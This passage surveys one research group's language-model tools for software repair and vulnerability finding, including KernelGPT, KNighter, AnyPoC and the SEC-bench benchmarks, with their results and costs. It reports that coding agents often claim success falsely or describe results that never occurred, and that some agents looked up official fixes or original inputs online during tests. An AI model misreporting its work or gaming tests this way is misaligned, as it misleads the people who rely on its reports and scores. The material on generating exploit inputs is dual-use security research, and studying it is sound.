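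The group has since reported 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent resolved 45.8% of issues with Claude Sonnet 4.5, against 43.6% for SWE-agent, which has nearly 7,000 lines of code and hand-designed tools. The difference is about 16 of 731 issues, and some of it could be chance because each issue was attempted only once. Xia and colleagues describe the agent as evolving itself, but so far this means writing tools, which it discards after each task. They suggest that later versions could save useful tools and rewrite other parts of the agent.

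### What the SWE-bench scores can show

Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments, so by late 2026 the scores of 79.2% and 45.8% show what agents could do a year earlier. They are also hard to interpret as measures of ability, because SWE-bench has had some faults that raise scores and others that lower them.

For the Agentless paper, Xia and colleagues read the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite and found that 4.3% contained the exact fix in the text and another 9.7% described every step of it. In 10%, the text left out essential information, such as the exact wording of an error message that the tests required, so a sound solution could fail. Another 5% suggested a misleading solution. They removed the issues with an exact fix, missing information or misleading advice, which left 249. The ranking of systems barely changed, so these faults had distorted the systems' scores more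 than their order.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to deal with unclear issues, but a 2025 report to the benchmark's maintainers described how agents could still find information about a fix in the project's stored history. Wei and colleagues delete this history before their model starts a repair, so that it can't earn a reward by looking up the answer.

Deleting the history doesn't stop a model from reproducing fixes that were in its training data. The issues in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, as Defects4J's bugs do, and outsiders usually can't inspect the training data of commercial models. The gains from Live-SWE-agent's tools are therefore better evidence than its total score, because the same model produced the results with and without the tools.

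## Finding bugs and vulnerabilities with language models

Repair tools start from a known bug, usually one shown by a failing test or described in a reported issue. Zhang's group also looks for bugs that nobody has reported. In its early work on this problem, the group used language models for fuzzing, which is testing software with generated inputs. These inputs have to be valid enough to run and unusual enough to reach code that ordinary use doesn't. A compiler, for example, rejects random characters as a syntax error before its later stages run. Examples copied from a manual will run, but the developers have probably tried them already.

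A language model trained on a lot of code can write programs that run. TitanFuzz, from 2022, used one to write and vary test programs for deep-learning libraries, and Fuzz4All, from 2023, extended the idea to systems that take other programming languages as input. For operating systems, the group had models write parts of the testing tools rather than the test inputs, so the tools run without the model.

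### KernelGPT

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs use system calls to request services from it, such as opening a file or controlling a device. Bugs in the kernel code that handles these calls are a security risk because attackers can easily make the calls. Syzkaller, a popular kernel fuzzer, generates sequences of system calls and has found more than 5,000 bugs that developers have fixed.

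Syzkaller needs a description of the data each call takes, the values allowed, and the other calls that must come first. Some calls can perform many operations. A number passed with the call selects the operation, and the rest of the data must be in the form that operation requires. Experts write most of the descriptions by hand, and many device drivers had none.

*KernelGPT* (Yang, Zhao and Zhang, 2024) uses GPT-4 to write the missing descriptions from the kernel's source code. It gives the model the function that handles a driver's calls. The model works out the operation numbers, then the data each operation needs, then which calls depend on others. If the function passes work to another that the model wasn't given, the model names it and KernelGPT fetches the code, for up to five rounds. Syzkaller's tools then check the description, and any error messages go back to the model for correction,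 much as failed tests do in ChatRepair.

SyzDescribe, an earlier tool, relied on fixed rules about how programmers usually write drivers. One driver kept its device's file name in a rarely used field, so SyzDescribe read the usual field and got the wrong name, while GPT-4 found the right one. In another case, the code defined a list and a count of its items. Rule-based analysis treated the two as unrelated, but GPT-4's description identified the count as the length of the list.

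Descriptions were missing or incomplete for 141 drivers and network sockets. KernelGPT produced valid ones for 127 of them, while SyzDescribe, which can't analyse sockets, did so for 20. KernelGPT described 532 new calls in 4.7 hours for $34. Syzkaller's tools catch few errors of meaning, so Yang and colleagues also checked 313 descriptions by hand. They found three with the wrong operation number and nine with the wrong type of data.

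In 24-hour runs, Syzkaller reached only 2.3% more kernel code with the new descriptions. Even so, fuzzing with them uncovered 24 new bugs, none of which Syzkaller could find with its existing descriptions. Developers confirmed 21 and fixed 12, and 11 received entries in the CVE catalogue. Syzkaller's developers also asked for one of the descriptions and added it to their tool after changing a single word.

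### KNighter

Fuzzing finds bugs only in code that the tester can run, and many drivers need particular hardware to run. A static analysis checker avoids this problem by searching source code for a bug pattern without running the code. Experts usually write these checkers, which takes a lot of time and limits each one to a few kinds of bug. A language model could read the code directly, but Linux has more than 30 million lines, too many to fit in the model's context window at once, and each thorough scan could cost hundreds of dollars.

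*KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had a model write the checkers instead. For example, drivers reserve memory with a function that returns an empty pointer if it fails, and the kernel can crash if a driver uses that pointer without checking it. The function appears more than 7,000 times in Linux. A model scanning the code directly would have to examine all of those places, and do so again when the code changed. KNighter uses the model once, to write a checker that an ordinary processor can run over the whole kernel as often as needed. The checker it wrote from one past fix for this mistake found three new bugs of the same kind.

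KNighter gives the model a past fix and the full function that the fix changed. The model describes the bug pattern, plans how to detect it, and writes a checker as an add-on for the Clang Static Analyzer. KNighter then runs the checker on the affected files from before and after the fix. The checker is valid only if it gives fewer warnings after the fix than before, and fewer than 50 in total. This rules out checkers that miss the bug or can't distinguish the repaired code from the faulty code.

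A valid checker may still raise many false alarms elsewhere, so KNighter scans the kernel with it and has a model judge five of the warnings. If the checker gives at least 20 warnings and more than one of the five looks false, the model revises the checker, up to three times. One checker had failed to recognise a proper check for a null pointer because the programmer had marked the condition as unlikely, which doesn't change what the code does.

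Using OpenAI's o3-mini, KNighter produced valid checkers for 39 of 61 past fixes, at about $0.24 per fix. After revision, 37 were good enough to use, and 16 of those found nothing. The other 21 produced warnings, which a model filtered down to 90 reports. Yang and colleagues checked the reports by hand and found 61 real bugs, a false-alarm rate of 32%.

That rate depends heavily on the filter. In a separate sample of 79 warnings from the valid checkers, only 7 were real bugs. The filter removed 50 of the 72 false alarms and none of the real bugs, although seven bugs are too few to show that it rarely removes a real one.

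KNighter has found 92 new bugs in Linux, including 30 found using a further 100 past fixes for null-pointer mistakes. Developers have confirmed 77 and fixed 57, and 16 have CVE entries. The bugs had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average. Smatch, a widely used tool with checkers written by experts, detected none of the real bugs in the researchers' comparison, partly because its rules didn't include which kernel functions can return a null pointer. KNighter gets this information from past fixes. It did less well on errors that depend on exact sizes or thread timing, which are hard to work out without running the code.

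The argument about cost still holds for newer models. In *Antiproof*, Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026) note that scanning one project directly can take hundreds of millions of tokens and several days. Their system also has models write reusable detectors.

Writing a reliable checker remains difficult, however. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of models and agents on 300 such tasks in several programming languages. The average success rate was 32.3%, and the best combination, which used Claude Opus 4.8, reached 45.3%. KNighter's higher success rate, 39 out of 61, is not directly comparable because KNighter had up to ten attempts at each fix and a less strict test of validity.

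### AnyPoC

About a third of KNighter's filtered reports were still false, and a person had to read each one to tell which. A proof-of-concept input is much stronger evidence that a reported bug is real, because it triggers the bug. It can be a file, a script or a series of commands, depending on the software. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), with Zhang as last author, presents a tool that tries to produce such an input for any bug report, whether a person or a program wrote it.

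Ordinary coding agents are unreliable at this because they tend to report success even when they have failed. An agent may write a separate program that imitates the bug and never runs the real software, or describe results that never occurred. AnyPoC divides the work among three agents:

- The first compares the report with the source code and documentation. It rejected one report about Wasmtime, a program for running WebAssembly code, because the report relied on an outdated rule of the Rust programming language.
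- The second writes an input, runs it and saves the results. It can also give up.
- The third runs the input again in a clean workspace, without access to the second agent's reasoning. It rejects inputs that don't trigger the bug or that need unrealistic settings.

AnyPoC also saves notes on each project's tools and build system for later attempts. In a test on 96 real bugs, with the first agent switched off, these notes raised the number of valid inputs from 56 to 65.

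For the main comparison, Zhao and colleagues used 96 real and 96 false reports about seven large systems. They ran AnyPoC with two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and also ran each agent alone with the same model:

| System | Real bugs with a valid input | False reports rejected | Average cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 43 | 4 | $2.42 |
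| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 62 | 82 | $5.02 |
| Codex alone | 47 | 14 | $1.26 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 61 | 92 | $2.61 |

AnyPoC costs about twice as much as Claude Code, so the researchers also ran Claude Code twice on every report. Together, the two runs gave valid inputs for 56 real bugs but left 366 inputs for people to check, compared with 82 for AnyPoC.

AnyPoC had already rejected half of the false reports in earlier use, which gave it an advantage. The other 48 came from the projects' public bug trackers, and the results on them were similar. AnyPoC rejected 40 of them with Claude Code and 47 with Codex, while the agents alone rejected 3 and 8. AnyPoC also rejected many real bugs, 28 with Claude Code and 33 with Codex, so a rejected report may still describe a real bug.

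The researchers then looked for new bugs in 12 systems, including Firefox, Chromium and the encryption library OpenSSL. A simple agent based on KNighter's approach searched for code that resembled past bugs and produced about 2,700 reports, most of them false or duplicates. Three of the researchers used AnyPoC to narrow these down to 121 new bugs. Developers confirmed 108, fixed 92, and added 46 of the inputs to their projects as regression tests.

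One of the Firefox bugs slowed a certain calculation without causing a crash or a wrong result, so AnyPoC wrote a timing test. The affected calculation took 165 milliseconds, and a similar one took 5.

### SEC-bench and SEC-bench Pro

The group has also built two benchmarks that measure how well agents deal with known vulnerabilities. For *SEC-bench*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with 898 vulnerabilities in open-source C and C++ programs. (Ziqi Zhang is the second author and Lingming Zhang is the last.) They had a team of agents rebuild the old version of each program, trigger the bug and prepare a fix. This succeeded for 200 vulnerabilities, at an average cost of $0.87 each.

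SEC-bench has two tasks. In one, an agent receives an error report showing where the program failed and has to write a proof-of-concept input. In the other, it receives a working input and has to fix the code. The best scores, both with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were 18% for inputs and 34% for fixes, although the same model could resolve more than 60% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Many of the inputs had to be correct down to the byte. A fix counts as a success if the program compiles and the input no longer triggers the error. Some of the 34% may therefore be plausible patches that break something else.

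The 2026 benchmark, *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues), uses larger systems and gives agents less help. It contains 344 vulnerabilities from the Linux kernel and from V8 and SpiderMonkey, the parts of Chrome and Firefox that run JavaScript. Lingming Zhang is the last author and one of two corresponding authors. An agent is told which source files to examine, what type of vulnerability to look for and what kind of error to expect. It has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers the bug, and it may not use a fuzzer.

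| Model | V8 (103) | SpiderMonkey (104) | Linux (137) | All (344) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 46 | 106 | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 26 | 72 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 29 | 54 | 31% |
| GLM-5 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Claude ran out of time on 208 of the 344 tasks. Counting only the tasks that each model finished, Claude had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 on all three systems. The 58% figure dates from early 2026, and OpenAI has since used the benchmark to evaluate newer models, including GPT-5.6.

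Other benchmarks count an input as a success if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the fixed one. Lee and colleagues found that this rule would have rejected 204 of the 464 successes across all the models, in some cases because the fixed version still had a related bug. They instead had a language model judge each input by comparing what happened in the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions. According to the researchers' own review, this model missed 13 successes and wrongly accepted 4 failures.

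Internet access also distorted the scores, as stored project history did in SWE-bench. In an earlier round, GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks, but some agents had looked up the official fix or downloaded the original input. The researchers reran the Linux tests offline for both GPT models, and GPT-5.5 solved 106. They had also tightened the grading by then, so losing internet access doesn't explain the whole drop. They don't describe an offline rerun of the browser tasks, where online answers may still have helped.

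Some agents triggered bugs other than the ones in their tasks. Two in V8 were new, and a third, in SpiderMonkey, was a duplicate. One of the V8 bugs let code escape a protective barrier inside the browser. Google fixed it and paid a $20,000 reward.

### Defence and misuse

Google also supports this work through a 2025 research award to Zhang, which provides $100,000 for a proposal called "Next-Generation Vulnerability Detection in the Era of LLM Agents." *CS professor Lingming Zhang given 2025 Google Academic Research Award* (Wranovics, 2025) describes the proposal as using language models for research on software security and privacy. PurpCode, a 2025 project from Zhang's group, is meant to prevent vulnerabilities by training models to write safer code.

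An input that helps a developer confirm a vulnerability may also give an attacker a first step towards exploiting it. Zhang and his coauthors present their tools as a way to find and fix bugs, and write little about misuse. Yang and colleagues mention malicious use of kernel bugs as a reason to look for them. The papers on KNighter and AnyPoC have no section on misuse. In the first SEC-bench paper, Lee and colleagues argue that people need rigorous security tests before they can trust agents in software development.

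Lee and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 because the cloud service they used had restrictions against misuse that blocked newer Claude models from offensive security tasks. Their public benchmark contains only vulnerabilities with published fixes, which limits its direct value to an attacker. But the agents also found new bugs in V8 while working on old ones, so the ability it measures is not limited to known vulnerabilities.
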